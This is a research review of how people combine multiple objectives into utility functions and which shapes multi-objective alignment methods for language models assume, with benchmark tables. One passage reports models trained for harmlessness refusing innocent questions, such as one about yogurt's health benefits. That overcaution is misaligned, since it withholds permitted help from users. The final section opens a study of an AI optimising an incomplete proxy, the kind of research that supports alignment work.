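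The method also treats every choice the user makes as correct. If she clicks on the wrong option, the developer may discard her true utility function, and the guarantee no longer applies to her. When only three answers are on the front, it would be simpler to ask her to compare A with C as well, which would identify her favourite without any assumption about balance or units.

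## What shapes do people's judgments have?

Methods that question one user at a time can find the option she wants, but they reveal little about the shape of most people's utility functions. Large collections of ratings and choices are better evidence of that shape, and can show whether people differ in how they weight objectives, whether they differ in how they combine those objectives, and whether a better-fitting shape would change which option each person gets.

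In the running example, someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 picks answer A, at (9, 2), and someone who gives harmlessness that weight picks C, at (2, 9). Their utility functions have the same shape and differ only in weights. A user who judges each answer by its lower score has a utility function with a different shape, and she picks B, at (5, 5). A mistake about that shape matters only if it leads the developer to give her an answer other than B.

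### Letting the data choose how linear to be

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study people who score something on several criteria and also give it an overall rating. A hotel guest, for example, rates the service, the location and the stay as a whole. Kitch and Shah want to learn the function that maps the criterion scores to the overall rating, and assume only that it is weakly monotone.

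Their method fits two functions at once: a monotone function f, and a weighted sum g with non-negative weights and a constant. If x is a list of criterion scores and y the overall rating that came with it, the method minimises

average of (f(x) − y)² over all ratings + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all combinations of scores in the data.

The number λ sets how strongly the method pulls f towards a weighted sum. If λ is infinite, f has to be a weighted sum, while if λ is 0, f can take any monotone shape. With λ at 0, f equals the average rating at each combination of scores, except where the averages would break monotonicity. For example, if papers with scores of (2, 3, 2) get an average rating of 4.1 and equally many papers with (3, 3, 2) get 3.9, f gives both groups 4.0, because monotonicity doesn't allow the second group a lower value than the first.

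Kitch and Shah choose λ by cross-validation. They fit f to three quarters of the ratings with each of 20 values of λ, then take the value that best predicts the remaining quarter and refit f to all the data with it. They prove that if the true function is a weighted sum, the method's error matches linear regression's up to a constant factor. If the true function is any other monotone function, the error still shrinks to zero as ratings accumulate, provided every combination of scores can occur.

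The chosen λ is also a clue to the true shape. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 ratings, cross-validation chose λ = 0 in 3% of runs when the ratings came from a weighted sum, but in 46% when they came from a weighted minimum.

Kitch and Shah also prove that even models much richer than weighted sums, with curved terms, interactions between criteria and a transformation of the total, fail to fit some monotone functions. They describe the error as equal to random guessing up to a constant factor, but the constant in their proof is so small that it guarantees an average squared error of only 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means being off by less than 0.01. The true worst-case error may be larger, and finding out how badly simple models do on real judgments requires data.

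### What peer reviewers do

Kitch and Shah applied the method to 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

Cross-validation selected λ = 0, and the pure weighted sum predicted held-out reviews worse than the other 19 settings. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. Better presentation, for instance, did little to raise the overall rating of a paper the reviewer considered unsound.

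This is good evidence that the ratings aren't a weighted sum, but not that a weighted sum is far off. Three criteria with four levels have only 64 combinations, so there are nearly 1,200 reviews per combination on average, enough to detect a slight bend. Kitch and Shah don't give the size of the linear model's error for 2026, but they do for other data:

| Ratings | Number | Squared error, weighted sum | Squared error, their method | Reduction |
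|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor hotels, 2019 | 332,000 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 11.6% |
| ICLR 2023 | 13,000 | 1.518 | 1.491 | 1.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | 28,000 | 1.531 | 1.462 | 4.5% |
| ICLR 2025 | 47,000 | 1.280 | 1.257 | 1.8% |
| Robot designs | 3,900 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.0% |

Only the improvement for hotels is statistically significant. Most of the remaining error is variation that no monotone function of the criteria could predict. For ICLR 2025, Kitch and Shah estimate that a better function could have removed only 0.03 of the weighted sum's squared error, equivalent to an error of about 0.17 points. The other 1.25 is equivalent to about 1.1 points. So reviewers who gave the same criterion scores still differed in their overall ratings by much more than the error from assuming the wrong shape. Kitch and Shah suspect that linear regression may be enough if the only goal is to predict ratings.

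The threefold difference in the value of a point also doesn't show that reviewers rank papers differently from a weighted sum. Suppose every reviewer gives a rating of 2 + t³/230, where t is the plain total of the three criterion scores. These ratings rank papers purely by their totals, but an extra point, averaged over the possible combinations, is worth 0.41 when the other criteria are at 1 or 2 and 1.19 when they are at 3 or 4, almost exactly as in the real data.

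The shape does matter once somebody averages the ratings. Suppose one paper gets totals of 6 and 12 from its two reviewers, and another gets 9 and 9. Their average totals are equal, but under the formula the first paper has an average rating of 6.2 and the second has 5.2. A conference that averages such ratings therefore favours papers whose reviewers disagree.

Kitch and Shah replaced each reviewer's overall rating with the one that the fitted function gives for her criterion scores, and accepted the 29% of papers with the highest averages. This changed 16% of decisions. That figure reflects how far individual reviewers depart from the common function, whether through different weights, a different shape, carelessness or good reasons that the criteria leave out. It doesn't measure how many decisions would change if a weighted sum replaced the monotone function.

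### From reviewers to other people

The fitted function pools thousands of reviewers, so it might be curved even if every reviewer used a weighted sum. That could happen if reviewers' weights were related to how high they scored papers, for example if generous reviewers used different weights from harsh ones. Otherwise, the average rating at each combination of scores would still be a weighted sum.

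Reviews written by AI systems might have had this effect. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, finds that reviews for the 2026 conference that relied more on AI gave higher ratings. Emi's company sells the detector behind these figures, and ICLR, which ran two detectors of its own, considers the accuracy of such tools "far from perfect". Still, Kitch and Shah found in older data that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 turn criterion scores into ratings differently from human reviewers, so mixing AI and human reviews could distort the pooled shape. Their results for 2025 were similar to those for 2026, but AI systems may have written some of the 2025 reviews too.

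The direction of the curve also depends on the task. Kitch and Shah found that, with the other hotel ratings fixed at three stars, raising service from one star to two improved the overall rating a lot, while raising it from four to five had almost no effect. Hotel guests therefore show diminishing returns, whereas reviewers value an extra point more when a paper is already strong. Perhaps this is because one awful feature can spoil a stay, while a reviewer is deciding whether a paper meets a standard.

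There is less evidence for other tasks. The robot designs in the table came from a competition in which 374 evaluators scored feasibility and novelty. A weighted sum predicted their ratings equally well, but a modest curve would be hard to detect with so few ratings. Kitch and Shah also cite interviews by Vijay Keswani and colleagues about who should get a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

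Unlike a reviewer, a user who picks an answer from an AI system chooses for herself and doesn't write down criterion scores. Some reviewers probably settle on a verdict and then adjust their scores to match, which would make the scores look more decisive than they were. None of these data test monotonicity either, since the method assumes it.

### Weights and shape in AI judges

AI systems now do much of the work of comparing answers, and a simple model predicts their verdicts fairly well. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. They fitted a weighted sum of each judge's attribute verdicts to its overall verdicts. For the 19 judges in this analysis, the sum predicted an average of 82% of held-out overall verdicts, with a range of 72% to 87%.

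This supports adding the attributes up, but not assuming that each term is linear. The attribute verdicts record only which answer has more of an attribute, or that the judge gave no consistent verdict, so they can't show whether returns diminish. The unpredicted 18% may come from interactions, inconsistent judges or attributes missing from the list. Cao and colleagues warn that their model "does not imply that judges combine attributes linearly".

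The judges weighted the attributes differently. When Cao and colleagues gave every judge the same attribute verdicts, the correlation between two judges' fitted weights averaged only 0.58, although each judge's weights were highly reproducible across halves of the data. One judge weighted following instructions more than correctness, and another weighted empathy more than correctness.

Kitch and Shah point out that fitted weights can mislead if the model assumes the wrong shape. Suppose an evaluator approves a design only if it is both feasible and novel, and treats the two criteria identically. She sees 10 designs that are only feasible, 30 that are only novel and 30 that are both. Fitting a weighted sum without a constant to her verdicts gives feasibility a weight of 0.6 and novelty a weight of 0.2, purely because she saw fewer designs that were only feasible. Another evaluator with the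 same rule but a different set of designs would appear to have different priorities. The AI judges all saw the same pairs, so different samples can't explain the differences between them. But only the weights in the model can vary, so a difference in shape would also appear as a difference in weights.

Changing the weights changes which answer wins. When Cao and colleagues refitted them to each dataset's reference labels, the judges' agreement with those labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Retraining the judge itself on all the labels beat refitting by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points for three of the four judges tested. Some of that gain may come from interactions that a weighted sum misses, but retraining can also change how a judge assesses the attributes.

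For some attributes, even the sign of the weight depends on the data. Choosing the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in the Nectar dataset, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. A developer who treats length as an objective and assumes that more is better would be right about Nectar but wrong about PPE Best-of-K. An AI system produced Nectar's labels and PPE Best-of-K takes its labels from benchmarks, so this difference isn't a disagreement between two groups of people.

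In the study's small human part, seven people judged 21 pairs of answers that Cao and colleagues had picked because AI judges disagreed about them. Any two people agreed on 93% of the attribute comparisons but only 58% of the overall choices, which suggests that people, too, can see the same qualities in two answers and still disagree about which answer they prefer.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared shapes more directly. They collected scores from ten AI judges, each with its own rubric, and trained models to predict an overall rating from those scores. A sum of curved terms explained 57.5% of the variation in ratings, and a neural network, which can also represent interactions, explained 57.8%, so interactions added almost nothing. The results don't show whether the curves were necessary, because the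 "linear" baseline, which explained 54.4%, only rescaled the judges' average or the best single judge's score instead of giving each judge its own weight.

The ratings came from a language model that played 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, so they aren't evidence about human utility functions. But they show that disagreement between raters can limit how well a model of any shape fits. The sum of curved terms explained 57.5% when Sprejer and colleagues took each rating from one randomly chosen character, and 69.5% when they averaged all 14.

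### Conjoint analysis

Since the 1970s, market researchers have used conjoint analysis to estimate people's utility functions from their choices. Consumers choose repeatedly between products that differ in attributes such as price and battery life. The researcher then estimates how much each level of each attribute contributes to utility, which is called its part-worth.

*ConjointNet* (2025) describes the standard version of conjoint analysis as "essentially a linear model", and *A Combinatorial Algorithm to Compute Regularization Paths* (2009) notes that analysts almost always assume this form. "Linear" here means what decision theorists call additive. Battery lives of 5, 10 and 15 hours get separate part-worths, which might be 0, 6 and 8, so the model allows for diminishing returns. It doesn't allow for interactions, such as a long battery life being worth more to a customer when the laptop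 is also light.

Noise can produce part-worths that make no sense, such as a lower value for 15 hours than for 10. Analysts can prevent this by requiring monotonicity. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) explains that in models with a single coefficient per attribute, they do this by restricting the coefficient's sign, so that a higher price cannot make a product more attractive.

Such a constraint should help most when there are few observations for each case. *Predicting Online Item-choice Behavior* (2020) estimates how likely shoppers are to choose an item from how often they viewed its page on previous days. With five days and up to six views a day, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible histories, many of them rare. Requiring the probabilities to follow an ordering of the histories made the estimates more accurate.

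With plenty of data, the monotonicity constraint has less to correct, but it may also reduce accuracy very little. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested it on predictions of loan defaults and found that the loss in accuracy varied between datasets and was often close to zero. Both results concern prediction in general rather than conjoint surveys, and neither shows that people's preferences are monotone. But they suggest that a modeller with good reasons to assume monotonicity will rarely lose much accuracy by doing so.

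### Ruling options out

Conjoint analysis usually lets a good score on one attribute make up for a bad score on another. Psychologists call a choice rule non-compensatory if it doesn't allow this. The best-known such rule is elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. Monash University's *Elimination-By-Aspects Model* describes a consumer who picks one desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains.

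Suppose a user looks for two features in an answer, a helpfulness of at least 5 and a harmlessness of at least 5. She picks B whichever feature she considers first, because B is the only one of the four answers that has both. If both cutoffs are 8 instead, she picks A when she considers helpfulness first and C when she considers harmlessness first. The importance of each feature then affects how often she picks A rather than C, but the cutoffs determine whether she ever picks B.

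Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions* presents elimination as a way of coping with choices too complex to weigh as a whole. Someone can weigh everything when choosing between two short answers, but probably not when facing 75 traffic-light settings. Later work in consumer research adapted the idea to continuous scores. *Elimination-By-Cutoffs*, for instance, combines sequential elimination with monotone utilities that don't interact.

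It is hard to tell from choices alone whether people eliminate options or weigh their features. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) shows that elimination by aspects can be derived by giving each feature its own random utility, drawn from a certain type of distribution. It also shows that the logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices, is a special case of elimination by aspects, so data that fit a logit model don't rule out elimination.

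Birnbaum (2010) proposes sharper tests for a related family of rules, in which people consider one attribute at a time and stop at the first decisive difference. Under such rules, two improvements that are each too small to reverse a choice can't reverse it together, though they can under a weighted sum. For example, a user who weights the objectives equally prefers A, with a total of 11, to D, with a total of 8. Adding 2 points to either D's helpfulness or its harmlessness only brings D to 10, but adding 2 points to both brings it to 12, and she switches. A developer could ask users to make these comparisons.

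### Decoys and other trouble for fixed utilities

Some patterns of choice don't fit any fixed utility function. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that under certain conditions people's preferences form predictable cycles. A simple rule can produce such a cycle. Suppose a user compares answers scored as (helpfulness, harmlessness), and picks the more harmless one if their harmlessness differs by at least 2, and otherwise the more helpful one. She then prefers (9, 4) to (7, 5) and (7, 5) to (5, 6), but (5, 6) to (9, 4).

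Decoys are a more practical problem for developers. A decoy is an option that hardly anyone chooses but that affects which of the others people choose. Answer D, at (4, 4), could be a decoy for B, because only B dominates it. If it is, more people choose B when D is on the list, which psychologists call the attraction effect.

Differences between users can't explain this. If each user has a fixed utility function, anyone who picks B from the longer list would also have picked it from the shorter one, so adding D can't raise B's share, whatever mixture of weights and shapes the users have. Elimination by aspects can't explain it either, because it amounts to drawing a utility function at random for each choice. The attraction effect also complicates the argument that a developer can safely delete dominated options, because deleting D may change what a monotone user picks even though she wouldn't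 want D itself.

In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. Some people might choose A over B when those are the only options, but choose B when adding C makes B the middle option. A modeller who only shows all three could mistake this for a preference for balance. The similarity effect is easier to reconcile with fixed utilities. Adding a near-copy of A mostly takes votes from A, because the people who like A split between the two.

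People tend to construct their preferences while answering questions, so a utility function may only approximate what they want (Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian, 2018, *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*). Modellers often treat inconsistent answers as noise. They can add a random error to each answer or let the utility function's parameters vary at random, which works for errors that go in no particular direction. But decoy options push people in a predictable direction, so collecting more answers only makes the modeller more confident in a biased estimate. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, review many violations of consistency and argue that a number of them are related, which also suggests that they aren't just random noise.

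In other models, an option's appeal depends on the other options available. Shiina, in *When Choice Effects Compete*, modifies elimination by aspects so that people also look for options that dominate others, and reproduces the attraction, compromise and similarity effects in simulations. With such a model, a developer could no longer learn one function and apply it to every set of answers.

A developer who wants to keep a fixed utility function can at least check how much the list of options affects people's choices, by asking some users to choose among A, B and C and others to choose among A, B, C and D. If B is clearly more popular when D is present, some of its support comes from the comparison with D.

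## Which shapes do methods for aligning language models assume?

Developers who train a language model on several objectives usually score each objective with its own reward model and use a training or decoding method that includes a rule for combining the scores. That rule determines which users the finished model can serve. The experiments below used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, so they are better evidence about how the methods compare than about how commercial assistants behave.

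### Users as lists of weights

The simplest approach describes each user by one weight per objective, with the weights adding up to 1. The developer trains the model with reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted sum of its scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. This takes a separate training run for every set of weights, so newer methods train one model that receives the weights as input.

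*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that takes each prompt and outputs weights for the objectives. In each round, the language model answers prompts under these weights and reward models score the answers. The method keeps the top 70% of answers and trains the language model to imitate them. It then adjusts the small network so that its weights suit the language model's new answers and stay close to weights derived from those answers' scores. Equal scores on both objectives give equal derived weights, while an answer like A, at (9, 2), puts almost all the weight on helpfulness.

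After training, the user supplies the weights, so the model still represents her as a weight vector. In conversations with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method's curves of average scores lay outside those of its competitors for both helpfulness against harmlessness and helpfulness against humour. On two measures of summary quality, it only matched Rewarded Soups, an older method that trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. When Xu and colleagues took the training weights directly from the reward models' scores, without the network, the results were worse than with random weights.

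Because the model learns by imitation, the weights partly act as labels for kinds of answer. Training associates equal weights with balanced answers such as B, at (5, 5), even though B never has the highest weighted sum. A user who asks for equal weights may therefore get B, or she may get D, at (4, 4), which also has equal scores.

### Training on the weights that do worst

A model that accepts any weights must still be trained on particular ones, and the choice affects its performance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compared three fixed ways of drawing these weights. Drawing mostly near-equal weights gave the best results when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

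Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution of weights during training. It writes the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and alternates between two steps:

1. It draws weights at random, lets the model answer eight prompts with them, and shifts the distribution towards weights that produced low weighted scores.
2. It draws new weights from the shifted distribution and trains the model on 64 prompts, with the weighted sum of the scores as the reward.

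Lee and colleagues used MAESTRO to train LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a set of mostly risky prompts, and tested it with 11 sets of weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO's lowest weighted score across these sets was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competitor. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each set of weights. On summaries, where the two reward models conflicted much less, a competitor's lowest score was higher than MAESTRO's.

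Choosing weights adversarially protects people with unusual weights, but it doesn't widen the family of utility functions. Suppose the model gives A to users who put more weight on helpfulness and C, at (2, 9), to the rest. Its lowest weighted score is 5.5, at equal weights, so the adversary will train the model there. But B scores only 5 at equal weights, so the training still favours A or C. The adversary also picks weights by the lowest score rather than the largest shortfall from the best possible score. At equal weights there is no shortfall, because none of the four answers scores higher than 5.5.

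The paper's theory has the same limit, since its guarantee covers only supported options. Mixing policies would remove that limit for average scores, but Lee and colleagues call this an idealisation for any single model.

### Power means

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, allow for users who dislike lopsided scores. They combine non-negative scores xᵢ with a power mean,

u(x) = (α₁x₁ᵖ + α₂x₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

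where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If p = 1, this is a weighted sum. As p falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit of minus infinity only the lowest score matters.

| Utility with equal weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| p = 0.5 | 4.87 | 5 | 4.87 | 4 |
| p = −1 | 3.27 | 5 | 3.27 | 4 |
| p → −∞ | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

B wins whenever p is below about 0.6. The family can therefore describe people who judge by the lower score, but not people who prefer extremes. It also can't handle negative scores, which reward models often produce. Xiong and Singh justify the formula with axioms from social choice theory, which is about combining the welfare of different people. It is less clear why one person should combine helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way.

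Maximising a power mean directly is hard, so the method turns it into a series of weighted sums. The developer sets a target c, and the target set contains every vector of average scores whose power mean is at least c. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Find the point in the target set that is closest to the average scores so far.
2. Use the direction from the current scores to that point as the new weights.
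3. Find the best policy for those weights and add its scores to the average.

Suppose the developer wants both average scores to be at least 5.5, and the method starts with A. The closest point in the target set to (9, 2) is (9, 5.5), so the method puts all the weight on harmlessness, and the next policy gives C. The average of A and C is (5.5, 5.5), which meets the target after two rounds, so the method returns an equal mixture of the two policies.

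This mixture is the coin flip from earlier in the report. It suits a user who cares about averages, but not one who judges each answer by its lower score. The power mean changes how the method trades off averages, but the policies in the mixture all come from weighted sums.

### Did the non-linear method do better?

Xiong and Singh tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B with p = 0.5, using five sets of weights for each pair of objectives. They measured how far each model's average scores were from the target set, so lower values are better. The table gives the mean over the five sets of weights.

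| Method | Harmless and helpful | Harmless and humorous |
|---|---|---|
| Projection optimisation | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Multi-objective decoding (weighted sum) | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Rewarded Soups (weighted sum) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Training directly on the power mean | 1.17 | 2.05 |

Projection optimisation beats weighted sums by a large margin for one pair of objectives and a small margin for the other. But its practical version averages the weights over seven rounds, instead of averaging the policies, and then decodes with a weighted sum, so a weighted-sum method could have produced the same final model. The weighted-sum baselines used the αᵢ as weights, which needn't be the best weights for reaching the target. The comparison therefore mainly shows the benefit of choosing weights to suit the target.

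Training directly on the power mean did worst. Xiong and Singh suggest this is because the method had to replace negative scores with zero, which left the model with nothing to learn from in those cases. The test also put this method at a disadvantage, because it applies the power mean to average scores, while the method applies it to each answer. In the running example, the method would aim for B, which has a power mean of 5, but the coin flip gets 5.5 on the test.

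In the worst-objective case, projection optimisation was compared with a method that directly maximises the lowest average score. Projection optimisation did better on harmlessness and helpfulness, with a lowest score of 0.03 against −0.14. It did slightly worse on harmlessness and humour, with 1.10 against 1.15, although the paper's text describes it as better.

The same approach can search for one policy that satisfies groups with different utility functions by aiming for the overlap of their target sets. In one test, one group's utility function had p = 0.5 and the other group cared only about the worst objective. Projection optimisation came closer to the overlap than its competitor in seven of ten cases.

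### Floors on the average

Some users find it easier to name a minimum than a weight. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to mean. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above a floor. (Xiong and Singh use the same abbreviation for their algorithm.)

MOPO learns from pairs of answers and doesn't need reward scores. If p is how often the model's answers win on the primary objective against a comparison model, and q how often they win on a secondary one, the problem is

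maximise p − τ × (drift from the original model), subject to q ≥ b.

The method gives the secondary objective a multiplier λ, which rises while q is below the floor b and falls while q is above it. For any given λ, the model maximises p + λq minus the penalty. The method uses a cautious estimate of q because a floor that is met in a limited dataset may not be met in use.

So setting a floor is a way of finding a weight. In the running example, a floor of 4 on harmlessness leads to the earlier mixture of A and C, which has averages of (7, 4) and meets the floor only on average. This mixture is possible because A and C tie when the multiplier λ is 1.

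During training, MOPO periodically resets the floors to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the model reached, instead of getting them from users. This avoids a search for workable floors and keeps the secondary objectives from collapsing, but the floors then reflect the model's progress rather than anyone's preferences.

Agnihotri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta on three objectives, with these average scores:

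| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

MODPO trains on a weighted sum, and PARM trains one reward model, which takes the user's weights as an input, to guide the language model. MOPO dominates MODPO but not PARM, because PARM is more harmless. With a much smaller model, phi-1.5, MOPO beat PARM by only 0.01 on helpfulness and 0.02 on harmlessness, well within the variation between runs.

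I doubt that much of MOPO's lead over MODPO comes from the shape of the utility function. If the model is flexible enough, every floor on an average corresponds to some weight, so a weighted sum could in theory reach the same policies. The two methods also train differently. For example, MOPO regularly replaces the original model in the penalty with a more recent version, which lets the trained model move further from the original.

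### Good enough, one token at a time

*Satisficing* is Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies it while a model is writing, so the model needs no retraining when a user changes her threshold for "good enough".

At each step, the method takes ten candidates for the next token (a word or part of one). For each candidate, it samples continuations of the answer and estimates the final score on every objective. It then calculates multipliers for the objectives with thresholds and favours tokens with a high weighted sum of estimated scores. To save time, it approximates the multipliers with a formula, so it enforces the thresholds only roughly.

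The case for a threshold rests partly on a small experiment. The researchers generated answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90% among answers scoring −12 or higher.

This suggests that −12 is a sensible threshold for this reward model, but it doesn't show that users stop caring above it. GPT-4 could only answer yes or no, so it couldn't record that one harmless answer was better than another. If nearly one answer in ten above the threshold is harmful, many developers would also want a higher threshold.

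With the threshold at −12, the method's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding, the weighted-sum method in the earlier table. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness, so neither method dominated the other, and different weights might have brought multi-objective decoding closer to the satisficing result. The threshold was fairly lenient, since it corresponded to a 50% rate of wins and ties on harmlessness. GPT-4 therefore rated about half the answers less harmless than those of the baseline model, which other developers had tuned for helpfulness.

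The method still has an advantage over a floor on the training average, because it reapplies the threshold at every token. If an answer starts to turn into A, the method should steer it back. For someone who wants the most helpful answer with a harmlessness of at least 4, this could produce B. An answer could still fall below 4, because the threshold applies to an expected score and because an answer may reach a point where no continuation is harmless enough.

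### A library of monotone utilities

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, assume only that utility rises with each score. They train a set of small neural networks, each of which turns a list of scores into a utility. The networks' weights can't be negative and their activation functions never fall, so no utility falls when a score rises. Adding 0.01 times the average score to each utility makes it strictly increasing. Training also pushes the networks to differ in both their values and their slopes, so that the set covers many different shapes.

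Each of these functions has its own token, and the language model is given only the token. The method labels every training answer with the token of the function under which it ranks highest compared with other answers. The model learns to produce that kind of answer when given the token. Later it generates its own answers, and the method labels the good ones and trains the model on them too.

Suppose the library contains the lower score, the average score and the higher score. B ranks first under the lower score, so it gets that utility's token. D gets the same token because it ranks second under the lower score and last under the other two. The token shows which utility an answer suits best, even if the answer is poor, so the later filtering matters.

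A user can find her token in two ways. She can rate some answers, and the method picks the utility whose values are closest to her ratings. If she rates A, B, C and D at 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the lower score fits exactly and she gets the right token. She can instead state weights, which the method converts into a target list of scores, and it picks the utility that gives this target the highest value. In the three-function library, this rule would never pick the lower score unless all three functions tied, because the higher score is always at least as large. Rating examples therefore seems much better for someone who wants balance.

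Of the methods here, only this one can both represent the user who judges each answer by its lower score and aim to give her B. It still can't represent people who want less of something, and it can only approximate a sudden threshold. Cheng and colleagues report that it satisfied users better than its competitors in a user study and reached better Pareto fronts.

### The four answers under each method

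If every method did exactly what its formula asks, with no penalty for drift, the running example would come out as follows.

| What the method maximises | What it returns | A user it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A or C | Judges each answer by its lower score, and wants B |
| Lowest average score | A and C, equally often | The same user |
| Average helpfulness, with average harmlessness of at least 4 | A five times in seven, otherwise C | Needs a harmlessness of 4 every time, and wants B |
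| Helpfulness, with harmlessness of at least 4 in each answer | B | Cares more about harmlessness even above 4, and wants C |
| A utility from the library (here, the lower score) | B | Has a utility that nothing in the library resembles |

### Metrics that can't see the difference

Even if a method served more kinds of user, the usual tests might not show it. Lee and colleagues use four metrics, three of them based on weighted sums. The inner product is the average weighted score over the tested weights, the minimum scalarised return is the lowest weighted score, and the preference gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest. The fourth metric is hypervolume, the size of the region that the average scores dominate.

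The table compares three models that all give A to users who favour helpfulness and C to those who favour harmlessness, and differ only in what they do at equal weights. It uses the same 11 sets of weights and measures hypervolume from (0, 0).

| At equal weights | Inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap | Hypervolume | Average lower score of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 7.41 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 32 | 2 |
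| A or C by coin flip | 7.41 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 44.25 | 2 |
| Always B | 7.36 | 5 | 4 | 41 | 5 |

The model that gives B comes last on all three weighted-sum metrics (a smaller preference gap is better). Giving B raises its hypervolume, but the coin flip raises hypervolume more. Only the last column, which almost nobody reports, shows that it is the one model useful to somebody who judges each answer by the lower of its two scores.

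Hypervolume also depends on where the measurement starts. Measured from (0, 0), B alone has a hypervolume of 25 and A alone has 18. If the harmlessness scale starts at −10 instead, B has 75 and A has 108. Lee and colleagues start just below the lowest scores among the compared methods, so including one very bad method can change how the others rank.

The other papers have similar limits. Xu and colleagues plot average scores, Agnihotri and colleagues average the scores within groups of prompts, and Xiong and Singh apply the power mean to averages. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* compares individual answers, but on one objective at a time, so its results don't show how many answers were both helpful and harmless.

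A test is also unreliable if its reward models are flawed. Lee and colleagues found that models trained for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, another common dataset, refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a different one gave them low scores. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, where refusing is more often right.

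Researchers could add better metrics with little extra work, since they already score every answer before averaging. They could report the share of answers that reach a minimum score on every objective, or put the objectives on comparable scales and report the average of each answer's lowest score.

### Why developers keep using weighted sums

Weighted sums have several advantages. A user of MAESTRO can change her trade-off by editing a percentage in the prompt. The ability to follow weights also carries over to new objectives. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could follow weights on humour and helpfulness, and its answers varied over a range four to five times as wide as those of a model without this training. Training directly on a non-linear reward can also fail badly, as it did for Xiong and Singh. For users who care about averages, mixtures of weighted-sum policies are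 enough to reach every trade-off on the Pareto front.

Weighted sums also work well with the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). When the score is a weighted sum, this expression is a product with one factor per objective. The developer can therefore train one model per objective and multiply their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Multi-objective decoding works this way, so the developer can change the weights without further training.

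Suppose the original model gives A, B, C and D equally often and β is 1. A model trained only for helpfulness gives A 97% of the time and B 2%, and one trained only for harmlessness gives C 97% of the time and B 2%. Combining the two with equal weights produces a model that gives A and C 35% of the time each, B 21% and D 8%. The combined model still gives B this often because the penalty keeps it close to the original model. With β at 0.1, B's share falls to 0.3%.

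A developer could use this to serve the user who wants B without training on a non-linear reward. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes an existing technique, best-of-K sampling, which draws several answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If the developer draws ten answers from the combined model with β at 1 and shows the user the one whose lower score is highest, the user gets B 91% of the time. With β at 0.1, the user gets B only about 3% of the time, so the method works only if training hasn't made balanced answers too rare.

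## What happens when a strong optimiser is given a utility of the wrong shape?

When a system picks one of four drafted answers, a mistaken utility function can do no more harm than the worst of the four. A stronger optimiser searches a much larger set of feasible options and may find some that the modeller never considered. The harm from a mistake then depends partly on whether the utility function omits an objective or includes them all but combines them wrongly.

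### Leaving an objective out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who relies on a machine to change the world for her:

- Her true utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every objective.
- The objectives compete for a shared resource. An outcome vector x is feasible if C(x) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and rises with every score.
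- Each objective has a floor, below which its score can't go.
- The machine maximises a proxy, a continuous and strictly increasing function of only some of the objectives.

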